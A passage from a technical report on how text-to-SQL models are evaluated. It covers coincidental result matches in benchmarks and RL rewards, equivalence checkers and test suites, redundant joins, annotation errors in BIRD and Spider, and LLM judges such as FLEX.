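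One wrong prediction is for a question about the college of a person called Katy who is linked to a particular major. The generated query filters on the first name and ignores the major. It presumably passes because the test database has only one Katy. For another question, about a patient's diagnosis on first coming to the hospital, the generated query leaves out the first-visit condition.

One of the ambiguous questions asks how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 met certain conditions. One query counts examinations and the other counts patients, and both return 2 on the test data. Either could be right, depending on whether the user wants to measure the hospital's workload or the number of patients.

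One faulty reference is for a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The annotator wrote the condition as `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, apparently to exclude both values. SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the second half has no effect and the query still includes patients with the value `'+-'`. On the test database, this query and the model's correct one both return 28 August 1989.

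If the sample is representative, about 26% of the 207 flagged queries were real mistakes by the model. That is about 54 queries, or 5% of those that had passed, much less than the 19% that the checker flagged. But the sample had only 50 queries, 13 of them real mistakes, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 40%. That range corresponds to 33 to 82 queries, or 3% to 7.5% of the passes.

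The 5% is rough for other reasons too. It may be too low because each sampled pair got only one main reason, so a pair in which both queries were wrong might count only as a bad reference. The checker also can't detect a mistake that the model and the annotator share, since their queries then agree. The 5% may instead be too high if some of the 54 queries give wrong results only on unrealistic data.

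When many systems disagree with the reference at once, the reference is usually at fault. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test with queries whose results differed from the reference's on some other database. The team also checked these questions and found 31 faulty references, three ambiguous questions and only two cases where the systems were wrong. Together, the two checks suggest that a counterexample is a good reason to review the pair of queries but not to mark the model down automatically.

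### Coincidental matches during training

Developers also use result matching to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many queries for each training question, and training makes the queries with higher rewards more likely. Usually a query gets a reward of 1 if its result matches the reference query's result and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong query that happens to return the right result on the training database also gets a 1, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

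Zhu, Choi and colleagues measured how often coincidental matches were rewarded while they were developing their training method, ReViSQL. They ran the VeriEQL checker on the rewarded queries over 300 steps of training Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. The checker refuted between 28.8% and 38.4% of the positive rewards, averaging 32.8%. The share didn't fall as the model improved.

In one example, the reference computes the average total of a customer's orders. The generated query leaves out the grouping by order and averages the prices of individual items. Suppose a customer has one order with items for 10 and 20, and a second order with a single item for 60. The order totals are 30 and 60, which average 45, while the three prices average 30. The two averages are equal if every order has only one item. Each of the customer's orders in the training database had only one item, so the wrong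 query earned a full reward.

The 32.8% and SpotIt's 19% are both shares of the queries that passed a result check, but they count different things. SpotIt counts one query per benchmark question and system. Zhu, Choi and colleagues count training attempts, 16 per question at each step, so one question where wrong queries easily match by coincidence can contribute many times. They also used training data with corrected reference queries, whereas many of SpotIt's differences came from bad references. A refuted query is therefore probably more likely to be the model's fault in their data.

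They also ran the checker with looser settings, allowing only two rows per table and 30 seconds per check, so it should have missed some real differences. But they reduced every column to a whole number or a piece of text and don't describe replaying the refutations on a real engine, so some of the refutations may be false. If they kept the original checker's bag comparison, the checker would also have refuted queries that differ from the reference only by a harmless `DISTINCT`. The net effect is unknown, and the paper, unlike SpotIt, doesn't report checking the refuted queries by hand.

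Zhu, Choi and colleagues also treat the checker as fallible, so they chose a small penalty for queries that fail it. A query that matches the reference result but fails the equivalence check still gets a reward of 0.8, before any deductions for how the model used the hints in the question.

### Testing on many databases

An earlier remedy was to run each query on many databases. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) makes "neighbor queries" by changing one thing at a time in the reference query. For the manager's question, a neighbor might have `>= 60`, `> 59` or a different column. The paper generated an average of 94 for each reference query in Spider's development set.

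They then created 1,000 random databases for each schema. Most values are random, but some are constants from the reference or values close to them, such as 59, 60 and 61. They kept a database only if the reference and some neighbour query gave different results on it, and had given the same results on every database kept so far. This left a test suite of about 42 databases per question. A generated query passes if its results match those of the reference on all of them.

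To distinguish `> 60` from `> 59`, the test suite needs a customer whose largest order is above 59 and no more than 60. The suite would then also catch the query with `> 50`, which wrongly returns the same customer.

Zhong and colleagues applied the suites to 21 systems. On average, a system's query passed on the original database but failed on the suite for 6.5% of Spider's questions. This rate was 9.0% for the worst system and averaged 11.0% on the hardest questions. These figures exclude mistakes like the one with `> 50`, because Spider's official metric at the time ignored constants. For a fair comparison, the team substituted the reference's constants into each generated query and accepted it if any substitution passed.

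Unlike the equivalence checker, the method handles any SQL that the database engine can run. Its main weakness is that it builds the databases from the reference query alone. Suppose a model adds `AND country <> 'Spain'` to the query for orders above 60. Random text will practically never spell "Spain", so the added filter removes nobody and the query passes the whole suite. An equivalence checker uses both queries, so it can set the country to `'Spain'` and find the difference. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their suites might not cover every part of a generated query. The suites can also miss rare coincidences. In one of their examples, `<` and `<=` give different results only when a dog's age is exactly the average.

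Random databases can be unrealistic too. In a table of basketball results, the generator may produce a game where team A scored more points but is listed as the loser in a separate column. A query that compares the scores would then fail against a reference query that uses that column, although both are right for any real game.

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) tries to make the data more realistic by having a language model write one extra database from the question and the schema, without seeing the reference query. A generated query must match the reference on both the original database and the new one. Scores for five systems on BIRD fell by between 5 and 9 points. On 135 Spider 2.0 questions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 40% by 10 to 14 points, depending on which model wrote the data. With the largest drop, 19 of the 54 queries that had passed now failed. As with SpotIt, these drops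 show disagreement with the reference, which may itself be wrong.

Evaluators need an actual extra database to run the queries on. When a language model in *The Stochastic Shift* was asked to judge queries by imagining a counterexample instead, it wrongly rejected about 32% of the correct ones.

### Which coincidental matches are hallucinations

A hallucination is something in the query that has no support, so leaving something out is not a hallucination. Many coincidental matches are therefore ordinary errors. The wrong predictions about Katy and the hospital patient both lack a condition that the user stated, and the query that averages item prices lacks a grouping. Everything these queries do contain refers to real tables and relates to the question.

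Other matches do hide hallucinations. The shop database allows both kinds:

| Question | Generated filter | Why it passes | What would expose it | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers in Germany have an order above 80? | `amount > 80` | Chi placed the only order above 80 | Ana orders for 100 | Error: the country is missing |
| Which customers have an order above 60? | `amount > 60 AND country <> 'Spain'` | No customer is from Spain | A new customer from Spain orders for 100 | Hallucination: nobody excluded Spain |
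| Which customers have an order above 60? | `amount > 50` | No order is above 50 and up to 60 | Ben orders for 55 | Debatable |

The last case is hard to classify. The manager asked for a limit, and a perfect debugger could correct the one in the query by changing a single number, which suggests an error. But the manager never mentioned 50, whereas writing `>=` for "above" misreads a word that is in the question. The limit of 50 is therefore arguably a hallucination, like filtering on `'FR'` when the database stores `'France'`.

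A counterexample shows only that two results differ, so it can't tell us whether the mistake was a hallucination. Klopfenstein and colleagues sorted their sample by which side was at fault, and Zhu, Choi and colleagues counted refuted rewards, so we can't tell from either figure how many of the model's mistakes were hallucinations. The published examples of wrong predictions are mostly omissions, but the teams chose them as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

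Some hallucinated queries return the same values as the reference on every database, so their match is not a coincidence. For example, the unsupported heading `amount_eur` never changes the values a query returns, so neither a larger test suite nor a higher row limit would expose it.

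## Redundant joins and unnecessary tables

A redundant join is a join to a table that the question doesn't need. Some redundant joins lose or repeat rows, so they can give a wrong result if the test data exposes the error. Others can't change the result on any database the schema allows, so comparing results can't detect them, just as it can't detect the heading `amount_eur`. The rules in the schema determine which kind a join is.

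### When an extra join cannot change the result

Suppose the shop's manager asks for the amount of every order. The reference reads `amount` from `orders`, and a model generates this:

```sql
SELECT orders.amount
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.id;
```

For each order, the database looks for customers whose `id` equals the order's `customer_id`, and it outputs the order once per match. Let $m(o)$ be the number of matches for order $o$. An order with $m(o) = 0$ disappears, and an order with $m(o) = 2$ appears twice. So the join leaves the list of orders unchanged exactly when

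$$m(o) = 1 \quad \text{for every order } o$$

Three schema rules guarantee this, and a fourth condition concerns the rest of the query:

1. **Unique key.** No two customers share an `id`, so $m(o)$ is at most 1.
2. **No empty values.** Every order has a `customer_id`.
3. **Guaranteed match.** Every `customer_id` is the `id` of some customer. Together with the second rule, this means $m(o)$ is at least 1.
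4. **No other use.** The rest of the query doesn't return, filter on or sort by any column of `customers`. (The `id` column is a harmless exception, because the join makes it equal to `customer_id`.)

The shop's schema meets the first three conditions and the generated query meets the fourth. Both queries return 50, 70, 20 and 90, and their results will still match whatever orders and customers the shop adds, so they are equivalent even if the evaluator counts duplicates.

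For a `LEFT JOIN`, only the first and fourth conditions matter, because it keeps an order that has no matching customer and leaves the customer's columns empty.

### Lost and repeated rows

The table shows what happens when the conditions fail. The last column applies BIRD's comparison, which ignores duplicate rows.

| Question | Extra table | Change to the shop | Right result | Result with the join | Does BIRD's check notice? |
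|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of every order | `customers` | None | 50, 70, 20, 90 | 50, 70, 20, 90 | No difference to notice |
| Amount of every order | `customers` | An order for 40 has no customer | 50, 70, 20, 90, 40 | 50, 70, 20, 90 | Yes |
| Customers in France | `orders` | None | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ana, Ben | No |
| Number of customers in France | `orders` | None | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Customers in France | `orders` | Eva, from France, has no orders | Ana, Ben, Eva | Ana, Ana, Ben | Yes |

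In the second row, the shop has started selling to walk-in customers without an account and has changed the schema so that `customer_id` can be empty. An empty value in SQL doesn't equal anything, so the new order matches no customer and the join drops it. The query runs without warning, and a manager who adds up the amounts gets a total that is 40 too low.

A declared foreign key doesn't rule this out. According to SQLite's documentation, a NULL foreign key needs no match unless the schema separately forbids NULLs. SQLite also doesn't enforce foreign keys by default. Unless an application turns enforcement on each time it connects, it can add an order for customer 7 when no customer 7 exists. SQLite will create a table whose foreign key points to a column that isn't unique, although it reports an error later if someone changes the data with enforcement on.

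This matters for evaluation because BIRD and Spider both supply their databases in SQLite. The two queries for order amounts are equivalent if "every database the schema allows" means every database that obeys the declared keys, but not if it means every database that SQLite accepts with its default settings, because an order for customer 7 is then a counterexample. The first reading is more sensible for judging a model, since the model had the declared keys to work from. But an evaluator who relies on this reading should check that the actual data obey those keys.

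The last three rows of the table join in the other direction, from `customers` to `orders`. A customer can have any number of orders, so the schema doesn't guarantee exactly one match. The joined query for customers in France would be correct if the question were which customers in France have placed orders. It passes BIRD's check on the original seven rows only because both French customers happen to have ordered something. Adding Eva exposes this coincidental match.

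Repeated rows can distort not only counts but also sums, averages and queries that limit the number of rows. When the task is to list the first two French customers in alphabetical order, the joined query returns Ana twice and leaves out Ben. Repeated rows don't affect `MAX` or `MIN`, because repeating a value doesn't change the largest or smallest one.

Human annotators make this mistake too. *Is Table Retrieval a Solved Problem?* (2024) describes reference queries in Spider and BIRD that join tables on two columns, neither of which is unique. In the Spider example, the query finds the area code for each vote by matching the state, but a state can have several area codes, so the query pairs each vote with all of them. The study removed such questions from its data. BIRD also has a question about the total number of phosphorus or bromine atoms in molecules with a triple bond. In a copy of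 the development set on Hugging Face, the reference query pairs each atom with every triple bond in its molecule and counts the pairs. If a molecule has two triple bonds, the query counts each of its bromine atoms twice.

An unnecessary join can make a query return no rows. In an example from *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models on Text-to-SQL Synthesis* (2024), the task is to find the models of cars that weigh less than average. The reference query gets the model from the `car_names` table and returns 230 rows. The generated query also joins `model_list`, matching its `modelid` column with the `model` column of `car_names`, and returns nothing, presumably because one column holds ID numbers and the other holds names. The LLM added this table even though it had the schema in its prompt. *SDE-SQL* (2025) also lists unnecessary joins among the mistakes that leave a query with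 no matching records.

These are easy cases for an evaluator, because an empty result fails the check.

### Finding a join that leaves no trace in the result

When all four conditions hold, the evaluator has to inspect the query itself to find the extra table. More test data can't help, because both queries return the same result on every test database, however many there are. A bounded equivalence checker that applies the schema's rules can report only that it found no difference, which is correct. A tool that proves equivalence for databases of any size would confirm that the generated query is right, but it would not detect the extra table either.

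Inspecting a query for unneeded tables can be automated. Database researchers have studied how to remove such tables since at least 1977, when Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin published a paper on "conjunctive queries", which join tables and filter only on equal values. They proved that every such query has a smallest equivalent form, unique apart from the names of its variables, and that one can reach it by deleting tables from the original query.

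Consider this query, which uses `orders` twice:

```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS x ON x.customer_id = c.id
JOIN orders AS y ON y.customer_id = c.id;
```

The query requires a customer `c`, an order `x` by that customer and an order `y` by that customer, but `x` and `y` can be the same order. We can test whether `y` is redundant by deleting it and trying to map each part of the original query to some part of the shorter one. Here `c` maps to `c`, and both `x` and `y` map to `x`. So any customer who meets the shorter query's requirements also meets the original's, with the same order used for both `x` and `y`. The reverse is always true, because deleting a requirement can't exclude anyone. So the two queries return the same set of names.

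But the two queries return different numbers of copies. Ana has two orders, which form four pairs, so the original query returns her name four times and the shorter one returns it twice. Chandra and Merlin's method ignores duplicates, as does BIRD's check. An evaluator who cares about counts and sums needs the stricter test that each row has exactly one match.

The basic method also can't remove `customers` from the query for order amounts. The shorter query requires only an order, so the customer in the original has nothing to map to. Without information about keys, keeping the table is correct, because an order might have no customer. The foreign key guarantees that every order has one, so adding that customer to the shorter query doesn't change its result and makes the mapping possible. Database theorists call this step the "chase".

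Finding the smallest form of a query is NP-complete and can take very long for large queries. Most generated queries join only a few tables, though, so a program can try deleting each one in turn. Nested queries, averages and other features outside the conjunctive class need additional methods.

In many database systems, the optimizer, which plans how to fetch the data for a query, can skip a table if the keys guarantee that this won't change the result. This is called join elimination. *Query Rewriting via LLMs* (2025) uses a language model for the same purpose, and one of its rewriting rules is to remove redundant joins between a primary key and a foreign key. An evaluator could in principle find unnecessary tables by checking which tables appear in the query but not in the optimizer's plan. This only works if the keys are reliable. SQLite doesn't enforce foreign keys by default, so the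 data may contain orders for missing customers, and a declared foreign key doesn't make it safe to skip an inner join.

### Women with accounts in Jesenik

Published examples of redundant joins are often less clear than the one with order amounts. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLENS*, discuss a BIRD question about a Czech bank, which asks how many of the clients who opened their accounts in the Jesenik branch were women. Leaving out an outer wrapper, the generated query with its filters corrected looks like this:

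```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT client.client_id)
FROM client
JOIN account ON client.client_id = account.account_id
JOIN district ON account.district_id = district.district_id
WHERE district.A2 = 'Jesenik' AND client.gender = 'F';
```

The model originally wrote `'jesenik'` in lower case and `'Female'` instead of `'F'`, so its query returned 0. With the right values, the query returns 23. The reference query joins `client` to `district` without going through `account` and returns 26.

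The error is in the first join, which matches client 5 with account 5, although the schema doesn't connect the two numbers and account 5 may belong to someone else. Gong and colleagues call this condition hallucinated, and it also fits the definition used in this report. Assigning accounts to clients at random would also put some women in Jesenik, so a count of 23 instead of 26 doesn't mean that the query is nearly right. On a smaller database the two counts could easily have been equal, and the query would then have passed despite the invented join.

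Gong and colleagues also say that the `account` table is redundant because `client` and `district` can be joined directly, but this is more doubtful. Both `client` and `account` have a `district_id`, and *Is Table Retrieval a Solved Problem?* treats the first as where a client lives and the second as where the client opened an account. The question is about where the clients opened their accounts, so if some women live in Jesenik but opened their accounts elsewhere, the reference is arguably wrong to count them.

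Another query in the same paper takes a valid route from `client` to `account` through the table `disp`, which records which client has which account. The query looks up the district of client 3541, and the paper gives it as an example of a join path with too many tables. But the query returns the district of the client's account, while the reference returns the client's own district. The two match only if the client banks in the district where they live.

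So the model may have been right to use `account` but joined it incorrectly. In that case the query contains a hallucinated join condition but no redundant table, and 26 isn't necessarily the right answer either. Choosing the shortest path between tables can't resolve this, because two paths through real keys can have different meanings.

### Bonds in a tellurium compound

Qu and colleagues illustrate their "join redundancy" category with a BIRD question that asks for "the bond type formed in the chemical compound containing element Tellurium". Their example leaves out the join conditions, but BIRD's schema and reference queries make it possible to fill them in. According to the schema in *MCS-SQL* (2024), three of the tables are:

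| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| `atom` | `atom_id`, `molecule_id`, `element` |
| `bond` | `bond_id`, `molecule_id`, `bond_type` |
| `connected` | `atom_id`, `atom_id2`, `bond_id` |

The copy of the development set on Hugging Face has the reference query. With full table names instead of abbreviations, it is:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT bond.bond_type
FROM atom
JOIN bond ON bond.molecule_id = atom.molecule_id
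WHERE atom.element = 'te';
```

The generated query goes from `bond` to `connected` to `atom`. The natural conditions match `bond_id` in the first join and `atom_id` in the second:

```sql
SELECT bond.bond_type
FROM bond
INNER JOIN connected ON bond.bond_id = connected.bond_id
INNER JOIN atom ON connected.atom_id = atom.atom_id
WHERE atom.element = 'te';
```

The reference finds every bond in any molecule that contains tellurium. The generated query finds only the bonds that a tellurium atom itself takes part in. Take a molecule, ignoring its hydrogen atoms, in which tellurium has a single bond to carbon and the carbon has a double bond to oxygen:

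| Bond | Type | Atoms | Reference returns it? | Generated query returns it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | Single | Tellurium, carbon | Yes | Yes |
| b2 | Double | Carbon, oxygen | Yes | No |

A database containing this molecule is a counterexample, so the queries aren't equivalent. If they agree on BIRD's test data, the match is coincidental. The `connected` table isn't redundant in this query because it changes which bonds count.

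In BIRD, these are two separate questions. The other one, "Tellurium is in what type of bond?", has a reference query that joins through `connected`. Apart from a `DISTINCT`, that query is the same as the one Qu and colleagues present as wrong. BIRD's reference for the question about the compound fits that question's wording better, because a compound includes all its bonds. The model therefore made an ordinary error by using real tables and keys to answer a slightly different question.

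The `connected` table in the example would be close to redundant only if the model joined `atom` to `bond` on `molecule_id` and added `connected` separately. BIRD has a reference query like this for a question about which elements are in a double bond. It matches atoms and bonds by molecule, then joins `connected` on `atom_id`, which only removes atoms that have no bonds. The annotator probably meant to find the atoms at the ends of each double bond, but the query returns the elements of every bonded atom in the molecule.

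A later version of the development set, also on Hugging Face, uses carbon instead of tellurium in the first question and chlorine in the second. The two join paths are unchanged. Carbon can form single, double and triple bonds, so with enough molecules both paths probably return all three types for the revised first question. If so, the new element makes the two readings harder to distinguish in the test.

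### Whether a harmless redundant join is a hallucination

The disagreement is about joins that meet all four conditions, such as the join from `orders` to `customers`. A join on an invented condition is a hallucination even if the count is correct. A join that repeats or loses rows is at least an error, because it can make the result wrong.

It is reasonable to count the harmless cases too. The unneeded customer table suggests that the model misread the schema, perhaps by treating a customer as necessary to find an amount. The same misreading can produce wrong results in other queries. In the cars example, the model also added a table for a column it already had, and the query lost all 230 rows.

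The join can also become harmful when a company changes its schema's rules. If the shop starts allowing orders without a customer, a saved report that contains the join will silently leave them out, whereas the plain query would include them. Someone reading the SQL may also wrongly conclude that the report is meant to exclude such orders.

One argument against calling the join a hallucination is that it refers to real tables, follows a declared key and gives the right result on every database the schema allows. People write such joins too. Two BIRD questions on Hugging Face ask in slightly different words for the elements in bond TR001_10_11. One reference query joins `atom` to `connected` and filters on the bond's ID. The other also joins `bond`, but uses only its ID, which `connected` already has. If `bond_id` is unique in `bond` and every connection refers to a real bond, the extra join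 doesn't change the result, and it would be odd to say that the annotator hallucinated.

The pair also shows how much the join-counting rule in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* depends on the annotator, since the longer query would get the label for one question but not for the other. Sometimes the model's query is the simpler one. *ACE-SQL* (2026) describes a question about which molecule a bond belongs to. BIRD's reference query goes through `atom` and `connected`, while the model's query reads `molecule_id` directly from `bond`.

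An extra join can be deliberate. In an SQLite database with foreign key enforcement switched off, an analyst might join `orders` to `customers` to exclude orders for customers who don't exist, even though the join looks redundant from the schema. A model's extra join could serve the same purpose, but that explanation is a guess unless the model's input included such orders or an instruction to exclude them.

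Cost is a weaker argument than it first appears. Joining a large table can take time, and BIRD has tried to measure this. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* page ranks systems by a Valid Efficiency Score (VES) as well as by execution accuracy. If $t_n$ is the running time of the $n$th reference query and $\hat t_n$ that of the generated one, the score is

$$\mathrm{VES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[V_n = \hat V_n]\sqrt{\frac{t_n}{\hat t_n}}$$

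VES gives a query 0 if its result is wrong. A query with the right result gets 0.5 if it takes four times as long as the reference, and more than 1 if it is faster. GPT-4 could therefore score 60.77 on VES in 2023 with an execution accuracy of only 54.89%. The human VES score was 90.27. BIRD added a revised version of VES in June 2024 to reduce bias.

An efficiency score can penalise a redundant join that execution accuracy ignores, but it doesn't measure redundancy directly. The penalty may disappear if the extra table is small or the optimizer skips it. A query with no unneeded tables can still be slow because it handles a condition clumsily. If the reference has an unneeded join, as in the question about a bond's molecule, a model can get extra credit for leaving it out.

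On balance, harmless redundant joins do not seem to be hallucinations. Under the definition used here, a hallucination has no support, but a declared key supports these joins even though they serve no purpose. "Redundancy" is an accurate term for this, and an evaluator can still record it because it may indicate that the model misread the schema. It matters more to someone who maintains generated queries for years than to someone who runs each query once.

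### How often passing queries contain one

No published study appears to have counted redundant joins among queries that pass. Qu and colleagues' figure of 15% doesn't separate passing queries from failing ones, and their example isn't a redundant join.

The nearest evidence comes from Gong and colleagues, one of whose automatic checks flags a query if it joins more tables than necessary to connect the columns it uses outside the join conditions. They ran the check on BIRD queries from three text-to-SQL systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported how often the flagged queries were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from their precision, recall and accuracy figures.

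| System | Passing queries | Passing queries flagged | Share of passing queries | Share of failing queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 545 | 46 | 8% | 16% |
| MAC-SQL | 903 | 37 | 4% | 10% |
| CHESS | 1,037 | 35 | 3% | 9% |

Between 3% and 8% of the passing queries seemed to have an unneeded table. This could be too high, because the check gives a false alarm when more than one valid path connects the tables. Some of the flagged queries may also have passed by coincidence, with a join that would change the result on other data. But the check misses an unneeded table if the query filters on one of its columns, so the true share could also be higher.

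In all three systems, the check flagged failing queries about two to three times as often as passing ones. This is some evidence that an extra table is a sign of confusion, but not proof, because hard questions tend to need more tables, which gives a model more chances both to add an extra one and to make an unrelated mistake.

Gong and colleagues also tried to repair MAC-SQL's flagged queries by telling the model to keep only the essential tables. This fixed 16 of the 61 wrong queries and broke 7 of the 37 correct ones. The model may have damaged something else while rewriting those seven, or the tables it removed may have been necessary, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a flagged table is safe to delete.

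Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and newer models may add fewer unneeded tables. Execution accuracy can't show whether they do.

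## Failures that are not hallucinations

A query can fail the comparison with the reference even if the model invented nothing in it. An evaluator who counts every failure as a hallucination will overstate how often a model hallucinates. The table gives five examples from the shop database. For the question about the largest order, suppose Ben has also placed an order for 90, which ties with Chi's.

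| Cause | Question | Reference result | Generated result | Which is right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference query | How many customers in France have placed an order? | 3 | 2 | Generated |
| Ambiguous question | Who is our best customer? | Ana (highest total) | Chi (largest order) | Either |
| Output format | What are the name and country of each customer in France? | (Ana, France), (Ben, France) | (France, Ana), (France, Ben) | Both |
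| Tied rows | Who placed the largest order? | Chi | Ben, Chi | Generated |
| Mistake by the model | What fraction of customers are in France? | 0.67 | 0 | Reference |

The first reference query joins customers to orders and counts the rows, so it counts Ana twice. The reference for the largest order sorts by amount and uses `LIMIT 1`, which keeps one of the tied rows and drops the other. In the last example, the model's query divides 2 by 3, and SQLite discards the fraction when it divides whole numbers. This is an error rather than a hallucination because everything in the query is real and relevant to the question.

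The main benchmarks contain similar cases. Zhu, Choi and colleagues describe a BIRD training question about male users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The annotator's query uses `> 10`, and it counts tweets instead of users. Another annotator ranked products by `UnitsInStock`, a column that the `Products` table doesn't have. If a model had written that query, it would be a hallucination under every definition discussed earlier.

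*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a BIRD question that asks for the "Doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a `Diagnosis` column. It also reports seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries strip quotation marks from the output. The questions don't ask for this, so an otherwise correct answer fails.

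Some questions have many right answers. One BIRD question asks for "any two papers" by a certain author, and a model that picks a different pair from the annotator's fails. Zhu, Choi and colleagues fixed this by making the reference return all the author's papers and accepting any two of them.

The data can also be at fault. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIRD's toxicology database violates its own foreign key constraints. Some bonds refer to molecules that the database doesn't list, so an inner join with the molecule table drops those bonds.

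### How often the benchmark is at fault

Jin and colleagues audited 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set. First, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model ran test queries on each database and reported any faults in the question, the hints or the reference query. Two of the researchers then independently checked each reported fault, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and added faults that the Arcwise team had found in an earlier audit.

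They found faults in 263 questions (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, they found faults in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries (62.8%). The table shows the kinds of fault in BIRD. A question can have more than one.

| Fault | Share of the 263 questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference misreads the schema or data | 58% | A query about schools lacks the filter that excludes school districts |
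| The question is ambiguous or leaves the output format open | 30% | Two tables have a `Diagnosis` column |
| The reference doesn't match the question's logic | 29% | `BETWEEN` includes boundary values that the question excludes |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 11% | A hint treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, but it includes kindergarten |

Not all of these faults make a correct query fail, because some don't change the result on the test data.

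Zhu, Choi and colleagues corrected a set of about 2,500 BIRD training items. They found at least one fault in 61.1% of the items, and changed 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the hints. They required each corrected query to return a different result from the original, so for most of these items, a model that wrote the corrected query would have failed the original comparison.

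Their first step used the same o3-based reviewer. It was right in 90.6% of its reports (precision) but found only 24.5% of the errors (recall). Jin and colleagues had found that it caught 138 of the 161 faulty questions in the Arcwise audit (86%). It may have done worse on the training questions because the experts there used a stricter checklist, which covered ties, duplicates and missing values. If it also missed many errors in parts of BIRD Mini-Dev, the 52.8% figure is too low. Newer models may miss fewer errors, but experts make mistakes too, and 16.2% of the first-round corrections failed a second expert's review.

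A third audit, *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found errors in 768 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions (50.1%) and 810 of Spider's 2,147 test questions (37.7%). It classed only 33 of the BIRD questions (2%) as ambiguous, whereas Jin and colleagues put 78 of their 498 (16%) in a category that includes unclear output formats. The teams agree that about half of BIRD is flawed, but they disagree about how precise a question has to be.

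### How corrections change scores and ranks

Jin and colleagues also randomly sampled 100 questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had faults, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to seventh. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

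With 100 questions, a few answers can move a system several places, so the exact ranks don't mean much. The team also reworded 19 of the questions, so some systems may have improved because the questions were clearer rather than because the grading was fairer.

For CHESS, we can partly separate these effects. Twelve of its new passes were on questions where only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of them its original query already matched the corrected reference. So at least 11 of its 38 original failures (29%) were correct queries. In five of the twelve, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. SFT CodeS-15B also left it out on two of those five questions, so it passed before the correction and failed after it.

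Yang, Wang and colleagues found that corrections lowered the scores of all six systems they re-evaluated by between 5.6 and 23.9 percentage points. RESDSQL fell the most, from 76.2% to 52.3% on Spider. The annotators often made a mistake on questions that ask for a count for each item, such as the number of flights by each aircraft. They used an ordinary join, which leaves out aircraft with no flights, instead of a `LEFT JOIN`. This mistake alone caused 103 wrong verdicts on RESDSQL's queries.

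The two results are compatible. The six systems that lost points all learn from the benchmark's training examples, through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, so they pick up the annotators' habits. CHESS, which gained the most in the other study, doesn't use those examples. A faulty benchmark can therefore reward a model for copying the annotators' mistakes and penalise one that answers the question correctly.

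### FLEX and its judge

Correcting a benchmark by hand takes a lot of expert time. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *FLEX*, instead had an LLM, GPT-4o, judge each generated query. The judge sees the question, the schema, the hints, both queries and a list of criteria. The rest depends on the ordinary result check:

- **If the results differ**, the judge also sees both results. It considers whether the difference is acceptable, for example because of the column order or number format, a second valid reading of the question, or a mistake in the reference.
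- **If the results match**, the judge doesn't see them, because seeing equal results made it too lenient. It looks for wrong columns or filters, mishandled missing values or ties, and unnecessary clauses.

To test FLEX, three of the researchers judged 200 BIRD queries from two systems, half of which had passed the result check. They considered 21 of the 100 passing queries wrong and 17 of the 100 failing queries right. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

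$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, which is 0.5 for this sample. Execution accuracy agreed with the experts on 81% of the queries, so its kappa is $(0.81 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.62$. FLEX agreed with them on 93.5% of the queries, for a kappa of 0.87, and on 99 of the 100 failing queries.

Agreement on new queries would probably be somewhat lower, because the team compared different judges and settings on the same 200 queries. Without the reference, kappa fell to 0.29, so GPT-4o could not reliably judge a query from the question and the schema alone. Stronger models may do better.

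Kim and colleagues then re-scored 50 published sets of predictions, 30 on Spider and 20 on BIRD. Scores rose for 36 and fell for 14, with an average gain of 2.6 points on each benchmark. On BIRD, SuperSQL rose from 57.4% to 64.1% and from third place to first. The six systems that lost points on BIRD were all fine-tuned models, which fits the pattern in the other two studies. Scores also fell on BIRD's hardest questions, where the original scoring had accepted more wrong queries than it had rejected correct ones.

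For the ten best systems on BIRD, the judge attributed 58% of the wrongly failed queries to differences in output structure and 55% to bad references. (Some had both problems.)

### Unrequested columns

An extra output column is the most disputed of these differences. It is the most common hallucination in Qu and colleagues' study, but the result can still contain the right answer. In their example about the tallest player, the query returns the correct name along with the height.

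Evaluators treat such columns very differently:

- *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) counts a result with extra columns as valid, since an experienced user can easily drop them, but counts one with missing columns as invalid.
- *Query Carefully* (2025) has a "Soft Correct" grade that tolerates added identifier columns.
- *EvoSQL* (2026) is much stricter. Its LLM critic can give a query at most 4 out of 10 for completeness if it returns a column that the question didn't explicitly request.

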